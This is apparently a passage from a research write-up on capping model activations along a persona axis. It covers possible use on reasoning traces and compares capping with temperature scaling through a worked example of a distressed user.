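The method might not transfer directly to reasoning traces, because its axis and threshold come from finished answers. Traces are a different kind of text, full of false starts and revisions. The threshold would trigger constant corrections during reasoning if traces normally have lower projections on the axis than answers do, and it might miss real drift if they normally have higher ones.

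Phi-4-reasoning became less accurate under steering, which shows that changing activations during reasoning can do serious damage. Capping could be safer because it makes smaller and more selective changes, but in a long trace it could alter thousands more tokens. Researchers could test this by turning on Qwen's thinking mode, setting separate thresholds for the trace and the answer, and capping either or both. Measuring accuracy and persona on the same runs would show whether steadying the persona makes reasoning worse.

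### Capping compared with temperature

Capping changes activations in the later layers, and the remaining layers turn these into token scores. Temperature only rescales the finished scores, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Suppose a distressed user describes a plan to cut off all contact with friends, and the model's next word will either endorse the plan or question it. Endorsing has a score of 2.0 and questioning has a score of 1.0, and capping would reverse these scores. The table shows the probability of endorsing the plan.

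| Temperature | Without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the harmful reply more likely without capping, because that reply is already the more probable one, but less likely with capping. Capping can therefore move the average reply back towards the intended persona, which a lower temperature can't be relied on to do.

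A lower temperature can still help indirectly by reducing the chance that an unlikely word early in the response leads the model away from its usual character. But it can't undo the effect of a user's messages, which explained most of the variation in the models' positions on the axis.

Capping also leaves random variation in place. When Qwen refused a harmful request in only half of its runs, it was close to a point where sampling could decide whether it refused. A model held at the threshold could be in a similar position on some requests, and a lower temperature might then make its behaviour more consistent. Running each conversation many times on each model, with capping on and off at several temperatures, would show how much each method contributes.
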